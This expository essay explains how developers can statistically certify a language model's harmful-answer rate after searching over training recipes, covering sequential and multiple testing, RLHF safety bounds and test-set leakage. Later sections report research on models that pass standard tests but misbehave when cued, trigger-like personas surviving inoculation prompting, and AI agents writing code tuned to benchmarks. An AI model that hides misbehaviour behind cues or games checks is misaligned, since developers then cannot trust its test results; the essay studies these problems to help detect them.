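A sequential test saves prompts by stopping as soon as the model passes, which is useful when judging answers takes a lot of work. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) includes such tests. For a 5% limit on harmful answers, a developer could start a running score at 1, multiply it by 0.98/0.95 for every harmless answer and by 0.02/0.05 for every harmful one, and certify the model once the score reaches 20. For a model at or above the limit,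 the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. After 196 harmless and four harmful answers, the score is 11.3, so the model has not passed, but 19 more harmless answers in a row would certify it. Checking an ordinary p-value after every answer and stopping at the first pass would raise the chance of wrongly certifying a model above 5%.

These tests limit the chance that an unsafe model passes to 5%, but more than 5% of the models they certify can still be unsafe. Suppose that 100 separate projects each produce one final model, and that 90 of these models are just over the limit and 10 are safely below it. If the test passes 5% of the bad models and 80% of the good ones, it certifies 4.5 bad models and 8 good ones on average, so 36% of certified models break the limit. A certified model is more likely to meet the limit when the search produces mostly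 feasible candidates.

### Testing several candidates

Testing more models raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. If 20 candidates are exactly at the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing an independent test, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates, which lowers the p-value threshold to 0.0025. A model that gives four harmful answers in 200 prompts then fails, because passing requires two or fewer.

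The table shows roughly how many prompts a model needs for an 80% chance of passing under a 5% limit.

| True rate of harmful answers | One candidate | 20 candidates, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 250 | 590 |
| 3% | 630 | 1,400 |
| 4% | 2,700 | 6,000 |

The correction slightly more than doubles the number of prompts needed. Distance from the limit matters more, because a model at 4% needs about ten times as many prompts as one at 2%. Constrained searches tend to choose models close to a limit, as the GLM-4 search did with over-refusal, and these models are the hardest to certify.

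Angelopoulos and colleagues turned this approach into a general method, Learn then Test, in 2021. For each configuration, the developer tests the hypothesis that at least one limit is broken. The configuration's p-value is the largest of the p-values for its individual limits. If the p-value is 0.01 for harmful answers and 0.03 for over-refusal, the combined p-value is 0.03 and the model passes at the 0.05 level.

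No further correction is needed for the number of limits, because a model that breaks any limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit. But each added limit makes it harder for a good model to pass.

Learn then Test can use fixed-sequence testing instead of Bonferroni. The developer puts the candidates in order, tests each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify an infeasible model only if the earliest infeasible model in the sequence passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. This guarantee holds only if the developer chooses the order without looking at the test data.

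Here four models with invented scores have gone through both procedures, each with 200 prompts and a 5% limit on harmful answers.

| Order | Model | Helpfulness | Harmful answers | p-value | Bonferroni, threshold 0.0125 | Fixed sequence, threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | J | 66 | 2 | 0.002 | Certified | Certified |
| 2 | K | 69 | 4 | 0.026 | Not certified | Certified |
| 3 | L | 71 | 5 | 0.062 | Not certified | Not certified; testing stops |
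| 4 | M | 72 | 3 | 0.009 | Certified | Not tested |

Fixed-sequence testing certifies K but never tests M, the most helpful model, which the Bonferroni correction does find. A fixed sequence therefore works well when the developer has a good idea which models are safest, but it can work badly otherwise.

### Searching on one set of prompts and testing on another

In *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) use the search for configurations to set the testing order. They use one part of the data to look for the Pareto frontier and sort its configurations by estimated p-value, safest first. They then run fixed-sequence testing down the list on the rest of the data. The method selects the best performer among the configurations that pass, or returns nothing if none passes.

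Much of that frontier is useless to a developer with a fixed limit, since it includes very safe configurations that perform badly and strong performers that have no chance of passing. A follow-up by the same group, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2023), *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization*, therefore concentrates the search on configurations likely to pass with little room to spare. It starts from the highest measured rate that would pass the final test. With m test prompts, Hoeffding's inequality gives

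τ_pass = τ − √(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

For a 5% limit, 5,000 prompts and δ = 0.1, the model passes if its measured rate is at most 3.5%. An exact binomial test would allow a measured rate of up to about 4.6%.

The search targets a region around τ_pass wide enough to allow for error in the search data. With 5,000 search prompts and the paper's settings, the simple formula gives a region from about 0.5% to 6.5%, though the method uses a tighter bound in practice. The acquisition function is the hypervolume that a configuration would add, measured from a reference point at the edge of this region. A configuration scores zero if the surrogate predicts a rate above the region, or if the configuration performs no better than ones that are safer than necessary.

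This rule uses only the surrogate's mean predictions, whereas expected improvement also uses their uncertainty. In preliminary runs with 10 to 50 trials, rules that used both often chose configurations outside the region.

The paper's theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the selected configuration meets every limit. It has two conditions:

- The search data and the test data do not overlap.
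- For an infeasible configuration, the chance of a p-value at or below any number u is at most u.

The binomial and Hoeffding p-values are valid if the test prompts are independent draws from the same population as the prompts the model will face. Jailbreaks can break this assumption because attackers choose prompts that are likely to succeed.

The theorem holds even if the surrogate is wrong. If the kernel is unsuitable or the search goes badly, the developer wastes training runs and may end up with nothing to certify, but the error rate of the final test stays the same. SafeOpt's guarantee, by contrast, fails if the kernel or the bound B is wrong. SafeOpt also tries to keep every trial safe, whereas this theorem covers only the model the developer selects.

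Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tested the guided search on four main tasks:

| Task | Setting to choose | Limited | Minimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income | Weight on fairness in training | Error rate | Gap in positive predictions between men and women |
| Recognising blond hair | Share of balanced data when retraining the last layer | Average error | Error in the worst group |
| Generating digits | Weight on a KL term in training | Reconstruction error | KL divergence |
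| Sorting news articles | Three thresholds for skipping parts of the network | Loss of accuracy | Computing cost |

On average over 50 random splits of the data, the guided search did better than grids, random search and other optimisers in almost all cases. In one comparison, it matched a grid of more than 6,000 configurations with 50 trials.

Three of these settings resemble a reward weight, a data mixture and a KL coefficient, so the study is closer to recipe tuning than most work on certification. But each of the three tasks had only one setting to tune, and the models were tiny compared with language models. The limits also came from the range of scores in the initial trials, so some configuration was likely to meet them. A safety limit should depend on how much harm is acceptable, even if no configuration can meet it.

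### When each candidate is a training run

Most work on these methods covers settings a developer can change after training. The Pareto Testing experiments, for example, vary how much of a trained network runs on each input. Farzaneh and Simeone restrict their monograph to settings such as sampling temperature and decision thresholds, because even one full training run of a large model is a major investment. They treat the list of candidates as given and ask what a developer can conclude about the final choice.

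Varying post-training settings can produce thousands of candidates from one model, so correcting for the number of tests becomes a serious problem. But a search over training runs has perhaps 20 to 50 candidates, and even a Bonferroni correction for 50 increases the smallest test for a 5% limit only from 59 prompts to 135.

If a decision threshold fails, the developer can try a stricter one without training anything, but if every shortlisted model fails, the developer has to train more models and collect new test prompts, since reusing the old ones would weaken the test. It is therefore sensible to include at least one deliberately cautious recipe in the shortlist. The model trained with it can go first in a fixed sequence of tests so that, if it passes, the developer still has a usable model when a more ambitious one fails.

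The developer should also set the search's threshold below the limit from the start. With 1,000 test prompts and δ = 5%, a model passes a 5% limit only if it gives at most 38 harmful answers (3.8%). The developer can therefore replace τ with 3.8% in constrained expected improvement. For configuration U from the earlier example, with a predicted rate of 4% ± 1, the feasibility factor would fall from 0.84 to 0.42. The search would then rank safer configurations higher. Nobody appears to have tested this change on training configurations for language models.

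The certificate also covers only the weights the developer tested. Further training, merging or compression produces a different model that needs its own test. A developer who searches with small models and then trains a large one has to certify the large one.

### A safety test at the end of RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies a final test to an actual language model training run. Its method, HC-RLHF, builds on Safe RLHF, which keeps the average output of a cost model below a threshold. HC-RLHF sets some prompts aside before training. It then trains under a stricter constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost, so that the model is more likely to pass later. Finally, the model answers the reserved prompts, and HC-RLHF calculates an upper bound on its average cost:

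U = c̄ + t · s/√m

c̄ is the average cost of the m answers, s is their standard deviation, and t comes from Student's t-distribution at confidence 1 − δ. HC-RLHF returns the model only if U is at or below the threshold. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer decides what to do next, such as going back to the original model. With 4,000 answers, a standard deviation of 5 and δ = 5%, the average cost must be at least about 0.13 below the threshold for the model to pass.

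The paper proves that the method returns a model above the threshold with probability at most δ. The proof assumes that the average cost is normally distributed and that prompts after release come from the same population as the test prompts. It also defines harm by the cost model's scores, so an answer the cost model wrongly rates as harmless counts as harmless.

The t-test would be a bad choice for yes/no verdicts. If a model gives no harmful answers to 100 prompts, the standard deviation is zero and the upper bound is 0%, whereas the exact bound is about 3%. Continuous costs avoid this extreme case, but the bound can still be too low if the sample misses a few very large costs. For bounded scores, the paper describes a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which does not assume normality.

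In the main check of the guarantee, 30 training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with δ = 10% produced no unsafe models. If the runs were independent, this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, just under the 10% that the guarantee allows. All 30 models also passed the safety test, so the experiment does not show whether the test would have rejected an unsafe model.

Another experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model at five cost thresholds. Safe RLHF missed the two strictest thresholds, −9 and −12, and HC-RLHF met all five. Each method had only one run per threshold, so seed variation could account for some of the difference.

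HC-RLHF tests a single model. A developer who uses it on 20 recipes and releases the best model that passes needs to correct for having tested 20 models, as with any other test.

### Averages that hide bad cases

Limiting the average cost can leave room for serious failures. If 95% of answers have a cost of −2 and 5% have a cost of 30, the average is −0.4, which passes a threshold of 0. *Beyond Average Safety* replaces the average with a chance constraint, a limit on the share of bad cases. It compares the fine-tuned model π with the reference model π_ref on a set of safe example answers. For prompt q and safe answer y, the degradation is

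Δ = log π_ref(y|q) − log π(y|q)

A positive Δ means that fine-tuning has made the safe answer less likely. The constraint is

share of examples with Δ > d ≤ α

where d is the largest acceptable degradation and α is the share of examples that may exceed it. The main experiments use d = 0.1 and α = 5%. Suppose 8% of examples degrade by 1 and the rest do not change. The average degradation is 0.08, which would meet an average limit of 0.1, but the chance constraint rejects the model because 8% of examples are over the threshold.

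Gradient descent needs a smooth measure, but a count of bad cases changes in jumps. The method therefore gives each example a penalty of max(1 + 10(Δ − 0.1), 0) and keeps the average penalty below 5%. The penalty is 0 for an unchanged example, 1 for an example at the threshold of 0.1, and 3 for one with a degradation of 0.3. Every example over the threshold has a penalty of at least 1, so if the average penalty is below 5%, the share of bad cases must be too. Training is guaranteed to stay within the constraint if the calculations are exact and cover all the safety examples. In practice, each step uses a small batch, and the resulting noise can cause violations.

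Tests of the method used models fine-tuned on data that was half harmful. On a sentiment task, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of harmful answers from Qwen 3.5 4B from 35% to 55%, while the chance-constrained version ended at 34%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the constrained version ended at 78%, compared with 91% after ordinary fine-tuning. It had preserved the safety of its reference model, which was already very poor because training on BeaverTails safety data had raised Llama's rate from 55% to 79%. A limit on how much safety degrades therefore cannot replace a limit on the rate of harmful answers itself.

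A developer can certify a chance constraint with the same binomial test by counting each example whose degradation is over the threshold as a failure. If 4 of 200 fresh examples fail, the p-value against a 5% limit is again 0.026.

An overall rate can also hide failures concentrated in one kind of request. A category that makes up a tenth of the test and has a 20% failure rate adds only 2 percentage points to the overall rate. Separate limits for each category would reveal the problem, but testing them takes far more prompts. SORRY-Bench has 44 categories with 10 basic prompts in each, and a model that answers none of the 10 could still have a true failure rate of up to 26% in that category. Certifying a 5% limit takes at least 59 prompts in one category, or about 2,600 for all 44.

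## What happens when one evaluation suite judges many candidates

Suppose a developer trains 50 models, each of which gives harmful answers to 6% of harmful requests, and the limit is 5%. The developer does not know the true rates and tests each model on 200 prompts. Each model has a 34% chance of giving ten or fewer harmful answers, so about 17 of the 50 will appear to meet the limit even though none does. The best-scoring model will typically give five harmful answers, a measured rate of 2.5%. With 2,000 prompts per model, only one or two would appear to meet the limit.

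Although each measured rate is an unbiased estimate of that model's true rate, the lowest of the 50 tends to be too low, because a model comes out lowest partly by luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If all the models answer the same 200 prompts, their measured rates tend to be too high or too low together. The average number of false passes is still 17, but the actual number varies more, and the lowest rate is usually less extreme.

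### Searching near the limit

A constrained search makes false passes more likely because helpfulness is often highest near the limit, so a good optimiser concentrates its trials there. Models just over the limit are more likely to pass by chance than models far over it. On 200 prompts, a model with a true rate of 6% has a 34% chance of appearing to meet the limit, compared with 0.8% for a model at 10%.

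The final choice can add to the bias. Suppose one model has a helpfulness of 70 and a true harmful-answer rate of 3%, and five others have a helpfulness of 73 and a true rate of 6%. A developer who picks the most helpful model that appears to pass will choose an infeasible one if any of the five passes by chance. If their measurement errors are independent, this happens 88% of the time.

Experiments on other kinds of tuning give an idea of how large the effect is. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for 11 language models on maths and law questions. The best prompt scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher on average when they picked and scored it on the same questions than when they picked it on half of the questions and scored it on the other half. An error of that size hardly matters for an accuracy of 30%, but it would make a harmful-answer rate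 of 5.5% look like 4.7%.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed published searches over the settings of conventional machine-learning models to look for overtuning, where a search ends with a configuration that is truly worse than an earlier front-runner. Among searches that had found a measurable improvement, about 60% showed no overtuning, while 10% ended with a worse configuration than they started with.

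Bayesian optimization overtuned slightly more often than random search, but by a smaller amount. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the surrogate smooths out some of the noise. They studied searches that still picked the configuration with the best raw score, and they think that picking by the surrogate's prediction instead could reduce overtuning further. A developer can do this without extra training runs.

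### How a fixed test set leaks

The 50 recipes in the first example could all have been chosen in advance. In a real search, each score influences the next recipe, so later models depend on the test prompts. An ordinary correction for 50 tests does not account for this dependence.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates the danger with an attack on a machine-learning competition. The attacker, who has to guess thousands of hidden yes/no labels, submits many sets of random guesses, keeps the sets that score better than 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 400 submissions scored on 4,000 labels, the combined guess would get about 57% of them right but would do no better than chance on new labels. The apparent gain grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of labels.

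A developer tuning a language model could get a similar result without submitting random guesses, by repeatedly keeping whichever data reduced failures on the same 500 prompts.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) bound the effect of test-set leakage by counting the models a search could propose. If the search has received k bits of information from the test set, it could propose at most 2ᵏ different models next. These models are fixed, and the test prompts affect only which one the search proposes. If a fixed infeasible model passes with probability at most p, the chance that any of them passes wrongly is at most 2ᵏ · p.

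The table applies this argument to a 5% limit and a total error of 5%. As in the smallest tests described earlier, a model passes only if it gives no harmful answers.

| What the search learns | Models it could have tested | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; one model | 1 | 59 |
| Nothing; 50 models fixed in advance | 50 | 135 |
| Pass or fail for up to 50 models, stopping at the third pass | 20,875 | 253 |
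| Pass or fail for each of 50 models | About 10¹⁵ | 735 |
| A rate rounded to one of 16 values for each of 50 models | About 10⁵⁹ | 2,709 |

These sizes protect even against a search designed to exploit the leak. Pass/fail results leak much less information than scores, and they leak least when passes are rare, because a run of failures, however long, is only one possible sequence of results.

Dwork and colleagues build two methods for a reusable holdout, a reserved dataset that analysts can query many times. SparseValidate answers any yes/no question but relies on most of the answers being the expected one. Thresholdout compares a score on the open data with the score on the reserved data. If the two are close, it only confirms that they agree; otherwise, it returns a value with added noise. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the reserved dataset,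 as long as the analyst does not overfit too often.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a leaderboard method that publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, it can publish at most about 100 improvements, however many submissions arrive. For k submissions and n test examples, its worst-case error scales with the cube root of log(k)/n, which grows far more slowly with k than an ordinary leaderboard's √(k/n). On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, it gave nearly the same rankings as the ordinary leaderboard.

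The Ladder tracks the best score, which suits helpfulness. Pass/fail answers are better suited to a safety limit, because the developer needs to know whether a particular model is below a fixed value.

### Accepting or rejecting without giving a score

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng et al., 2026) turns the counting argument into REUSE, a procedure for AI agents that improve a system over many rounds. In each round, an agent proposes K changes, and REUSE compares each changed system with the current one on a fixed test set. The agent learns only which change, if any, was accepted, but it can get detailed scores from separate development data.

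REUSE divides its total allowed error α among all the comparisons that any sequence of decisions could lead to. In round t, after p accepted changes, each comparison gets

δ = α · w_t · v_p / (C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1))

C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p acceptances among the earlier rounds, and the powers of K count the possible choices of candidate at each acceptance and the K candidates now being compared. The weights w_t = 1/(t(t + 1)) and v_p = 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)) keep the total at or below α. The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every accepted change in the whole run is a real improvement.

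The required evidence increases quickly. With α = 5% and eight candidates per round, δ is about one in nine billion in round 20 after two acceptances. If the old and new systems differ on 10% of 2,000 test tasks, the method can then reliably detect only improvements above about 4.9 percentage points. With 10,000 tasks, this threshold falls to 2.2 points.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a small model that classifies forest cover. A language model proposed changes to it for 200 rounds, and they repeated this with 30 random seeds. They measured true improvement on 50,000 separate examples.

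| Acceptance rule | Final gain, 2,000 tests | False acceptances | Final gain, 10,000 tests | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight, if better than the current system | 7.04 points | 75 | 7.19 points | 71 |
| Each comparison tested at 5% | 6.45 points | 4 | 7.23 points | 3 |
| Bonferroni correction | 2.35 points | 0 | 6.90 points | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 points | 0 | 7.19 points | 0 |

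The simplest rule accepted many changes that did not help, but its final performance was as good as REUSE's because the real improvements outweighed the false ones. With a safety limit, however, one false acceptance can release a model that violates the limit.

The Bonferroni correction also produced no false acceptances, although it does not account for adaptive reuse, so the experiment does not show that counting decision histories is necessary. The advantage of REUSE with 2,000 tests probably comes from how it divides its allowed error across rounds. If half of δ goes to the acceptance test, its threshold is 25 times as lenient as Bonferroni's in the first round, when large improvements are easiest to find.

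REUSE tests whether one system is better than another, and Sun and colleagues leave safety measures to future work. A developer could keep REUSE's counting and replace the comparison between systems with a binomial test against the limit, as in the earlier table.

### Feedback on several measures

A safety search usually scores each candidate on at least helpfulness, harmful answers and over-refusal. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that using several scores can make a test set unreliable sooner. Each new record reveals information about the test set. With one score, new records become rare, but if users can choose how to weight several scores, many more models can be the best under some weighting.

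For a fixed number of measures, the worst-case test set size needed to track the best model grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions k. Once there are about log k measures, it grows with √k.

Allouah and Duchi also ran an attack on saved results from four language model benchmarks with five to ten measures each. They randomly generated routers, which send each question to one of two models, and combined the successful ones by majority vote. In one version of the attack, they received only new records on a single overall score. In the other, they received the full scores of every router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on all measures. The final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials with the single score and 95.2% with the fuller feedback.

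The attacks used 2,048 or 32,768 submissions, far more than anyone could train as separate models. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Their theory also suggests a way to reduce it. The number of possible records can grow exponentially with the number of measures when users may choose any weighting, but only linearly when users look at one measure at a time. A developer who sets fixed limits in advance doesn't need to see every trade-off, and can use the reserved test only to check whether a model meets all the limits.

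### Why ordinary searches overfit less

Most developers do not attack their own test sets. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) argue that successful training strategies have very short descriptions, which leave little room for details of the test data. They had Claude agents develop models for eight tasks, including image recognition and reward modelling. Another agent summarised each successful strategy in at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent then had to reproduce the result from that summary and the training data, without seeing the validation set.

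The fresh agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. In a separate experiment, the agents learned only whether each model beat the previous best. On all eight tasks, they did as well as agents that saw exact scores, so withholding exact scores may hurt a search very little.

The researchers then gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. Fresh agents given short summaries failed to reproduce any of these 38 results, and they also failed on 6 of the other 64. A developer could use the same check on a suspiciously good recipe.

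The argument works especially well for Bayesian optimization over a few settings. AutoPipe's search space had 34,992 configurations. If the developer trains each configuration at most once, with a seed chosen in advance, the search can produce at most 34,992 different models, however it uses the test results. Under the rule that a model must give no harmful answers, 263 prompts would be enough to cover all of them, even if the search used exact scores. This limit on the number of models does not apply to an agent that writes its own training data.

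*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) shows that a freer search can produce programs tuned to a benchmark even when nobody asks the models to exploit it. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote programs for graphics chips, and a simple loop kept each new version that ran faster on a few measured configurations. Of 53 programs that improved on the measured configurations, 16 showed no real improvement on a held-out one. For two of the 16, the hardware left no room for improvement, but most of the others were tuned to the measured configurations. One program had a special path for the only configuration its benchmark measured. It ran 8.1 times as fast as the original on that configuration and 10% slower than the original on the held-out one.

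Three task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and some of the winning programs included special code for it. When Gallego removed this information, the special code disappeared, and one model's result on the held-out configuration fell from 2.3 times the original speed to 0.68 times.

The study used one type of chip and mostly one search per task and model, so the exact failure rate is uncertain. Overfitting was much easier with only a handful of measured configurations than it would be with hundreds of prompts. But a safety suite may have 500 prompts built from only ten jailbreak templates. An agent that writes training data could teach a model to refuse only those ten templates, and new prompts built from them would not reveal the problem.

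### Rankings and limits

Heavily reused benchmarks have remained more reliable than worst-case theory suggests. Bertran and colleagues summarise two studies from 2019. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had used for years. Accuracy was clearly lower on the new images, but improvements on the old tests largely carried over to the new ones. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 machine-learning competitions and found little sign of serious overfitting.

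Only the order of the candidates matters when choosing the most helpful model. Schneider and colleagues say that the absolute value of a validation error does not matter, since its main use is to rank configurations. With a safety limit, however, the absolute value determines whether a model is acceptable. Harmful-answer rates can rise on new prompts without changing the ranking, pushing some models over the limit. The same can happen when recipes are moved from a small model to a large one.

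Overfitting was probably not the main cause of the lower accuracy on the new images, because it should also have erased some of the improvements. The 2019 studies therefore make it less likely that a few dozen training runs will badly overfit a large suite. However, a model can still break its limit on new prompts without overfitting, so the studies do not assure a developer that a measured rate will hold elsewhere. Many safety suites are also small, so ordinary selection bias can be large even without adaptive reuse.

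### What to release, reserve and replace

The developer should search on one pool of prompts and reserve another for the final test, as in the guided search of Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues. The search pool should give exact scores because the surrogate needs them, but the developer should preferably choose the shortlist from the surrogate's predictions.

When developers test a model on the reserved pool, they should see only whether it meets every limit. Scores for each type of harm would leak more information about the pool, and so would the failed conversations. A developer who reads those conversations and writes training data to fix the failures has learned far more than the one bit in a pass-or-fail result, and should move those prompts to the search pool.

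Reusing a whole reserve of prompts for every decision can be better than using fresh prompts each time. Suppose a developer has 5,000 reserved prompts and expects to test ten models in sequence. With a separate block of 500 prompts for each test and a total error of 5%, a model passes a 5% limit only if its measured rate is at most 2.4%. If the developer instead uses all 5,000 prompts every time and releases only pass or fail, the correction has to cover 1,023 possible models, but a model can pass with a measured rate of up to about 3.8%. The larger sample more than makes up for the stricter correction.

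The same reasoning lets a developer test a second shortlist when every model on the first one fails. If five models fail and the developer learns only that they failed, the developer can test five more on the same prompts with a correction for ten tests. The developer has to plan for this by reserving part of the allowed error before the first test.

Developers need new prompts when they have used up the planned number of tests, when the people or agents choosing recipes have seen exact scores or failed answers, or when users start making requests that the old prompts do not represent. Some of the reserved prompts should also differ in kind from those in the search pool, for example by using jailbreak templates, languages or types of harm absent from that pool. Developers should keep those choices out of any task description an agent can read.

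## Experiments on models that pass the tests and still misbehave

New prompts protect a developer against luck and overfitting, but only if they test for the right behaviour. A model can behave well on standard questions but badly when a request resembles part of its training data or shows no sign of being a test, and adding more standard questions would not reveal the problem.

### Selecting with a test and training against it

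Suppose that 10% of a developer's recipes produce aligned models, meaning models that behave well in use as well as in tests. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 recipes, 90 of the 100 good ones and 90 of the 900 bad ones then produce models that pass. A developer who tries recipes at random until a model passes therefore gets an aligned model with probability 50%, after 5.6 training runs on average. In general,

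odds(aligned | pass) = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] · odds(aligned)

Here the ratio in brackets is 9 and the odds before the test are 1 to 9, so the odds after a pass are even.

The developer could instead add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. If a tiny change in the weights would let a misaligned model pass, gradient descent will probably find that change before the larger one that would make the model aligned. Passing the test would then be no evidence of alignment, and the chance of an aligned model may stay at 10%. Unlike the 50%, which follows from the assumptions, this 10% is a guess about how training would go.

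This is an argument for keeping a safety test out of training and using it only to choose between finished models, but the benefit can be small. If 1% of recipes are good and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. In the original example, passing two such tests raises the chance from 50% to 90%.

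The calculation also assumes that recipes succeed or fail independently. One developer's recipes usually share a base model and much of their data, so they may all fail together. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the recipes are good and that none are. The average is still 10%, but trying recipes until one passes now yields an aligned model only 35% of the time, because the developer eventually finds a passing model even when no recipe works. A long run of failures is a reason to trust the eventual pass less. If ten models fail before the eleventh passes, the chance that the eleventh is aligned is 19%.

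Another objection is that training and testing are never fully separate. The ordinary training objective already rewards behaviour associated with alignment, such as honest answers, and removing those rewards to keep a test independent could make every model worse. Training on the test can also be better than using it to select models. If training on it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, that would still be better than the 50% from selection, even if the test became useless.

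Like random resampling, Bayesian optimization only chooses among the models that its recipes produce, so with a few fixed settings it cannot find a way around the test that no recipe leads to. But like gradient descent, it uses earlier scores to move towards models that pass, so the result depends on where those models are in the search space. Suppose that in the first example 90 bad recipes always pass and the other 810 bad ones always fail. A search that found the region with the highest pass rate would end up among the 90 bad recipes, because the good ones pass only 90% of the time. If instead the good recipes were close together and the 90 bad ones were scattered, a surrogate would tend to steer the search towards the good ones, and the chance of an aligned model could be above 50%. Nobody appears to have measured which pattern is more common.

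The risk also depends on the amount of selection. Picking one of 50 random recipes can make any particular kind of model at most 50 times as likely, so an evasion that occurs in one recipe in a million has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of being picked. A guided search can exceed this limit, and an AI agent that writes its own training data can exceed it by far more. If a recipe's reward model resembles the judge in the evaluation suite, gradient descent already optimizes against the test within each run, so the developer should use a different judge for the final test.

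### Misbehaviour that standard questions miss

Training a language model on narrow harmful data can cause broad misbehaviour, known as emergent misalignment. Developers have tried to prevent it by diluting the harmful data with harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, or rewording the training prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested all three remedies. Each reduced or eliminated misaligned answers to standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck, but the misbehaviour often returned when a question contained a cue from the harmful data.

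In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on cooking instructions in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When fish dishes made up 20% of the data, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. However, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, as were 8.7% when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

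Other experiments used programming examples in which the assistant writes insecure code without being asked to or warning the user. The cue for the first five rows of the table was an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. For the last row, the training prompts requested insecure code for teaching purposes, and the cue was a similar request for class materials.

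| Training data | Model | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
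| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

Training on harmless chat afterwards worked far better than mixing it in, but a developer who used only the standard questions would hardly see the difference, because both methods score near zero on them.

A search over data mixtures could easily choose one of these models. Suppose a collection of code improves programming scores but contains insecure examples that nobody has noticed, and the developer allows at most 1% misaligned answers to standard questions. If the collection affected GPT-4o as the insecure code did, every tested mixture containing up to 90% of its data from the collection would meet that limit. The search would then choose the share with the best programming score. Leaving out the collection would remove the problem, but it would also lower the programming score, and the search could meet the limit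 without doing so.

Certification would not help either. A model that gave three misaligned answers to 800 different standard questions would pass an exact test of a 1% limit at δ = 5%, and the result would be correct for questions of that kind. Even a representative sample of real requests could miss the problem if the cue were rare, so the developer needs a separate limit for requests that contain the cue.

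To set one, the developer could take the formats and topics of each data source and rewrite the standard questions to match. This takes more evaluation but no more training. However, it finds only the cues the developer thinks to try, and some are hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 personal answers that matched Hitler's biography and shared an unusual format. When asked its name in that format, the model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time.

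They then tried inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the unwanted behaviour seem requested. With the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", nine of ten training runs largely or completely suppressed the answer. When they put the same instruction back during testing, those nine models gave it almost every time. An instruction never to adopt an unexpected character also brought it back at substantial rates. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never gave the answer and others gave it 90% of the time, although the models differed only in their random seed.

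These results also suggest that the rate is harder for the surrogate to predict. The average rate with the coding cue rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but on some individual questions it peaked at a middle share or jumped once the share passed a threshold. Tests of six models at each of three key shares confirmed that the peaks were not noise.

The experiments used deliberately harmful data, often in much larger shares than a developer would include by accident. But models still gave misaligned answers when the coding cue was present, even with only 5% insecure code in the data. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers a less artificial setting, lists as a limitation that misbehaviour tied to particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

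### When higher scores go with worse behaviour

Whether selection makes a model worse depends on how the score relates to behaviour it does not measure. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) analyse methods that generate several answers to a prompt, pick the one with the highest score and train the model on it. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is misaligned. They prove that if η never falls as s rises, the picked answer is at least as likely to be misaligned as a random one, and picking from more answers never lowers that risk. If η never rises, the picked answer is at most as likely to be misaligned as a random one, and picking from more answers never increases the risk.

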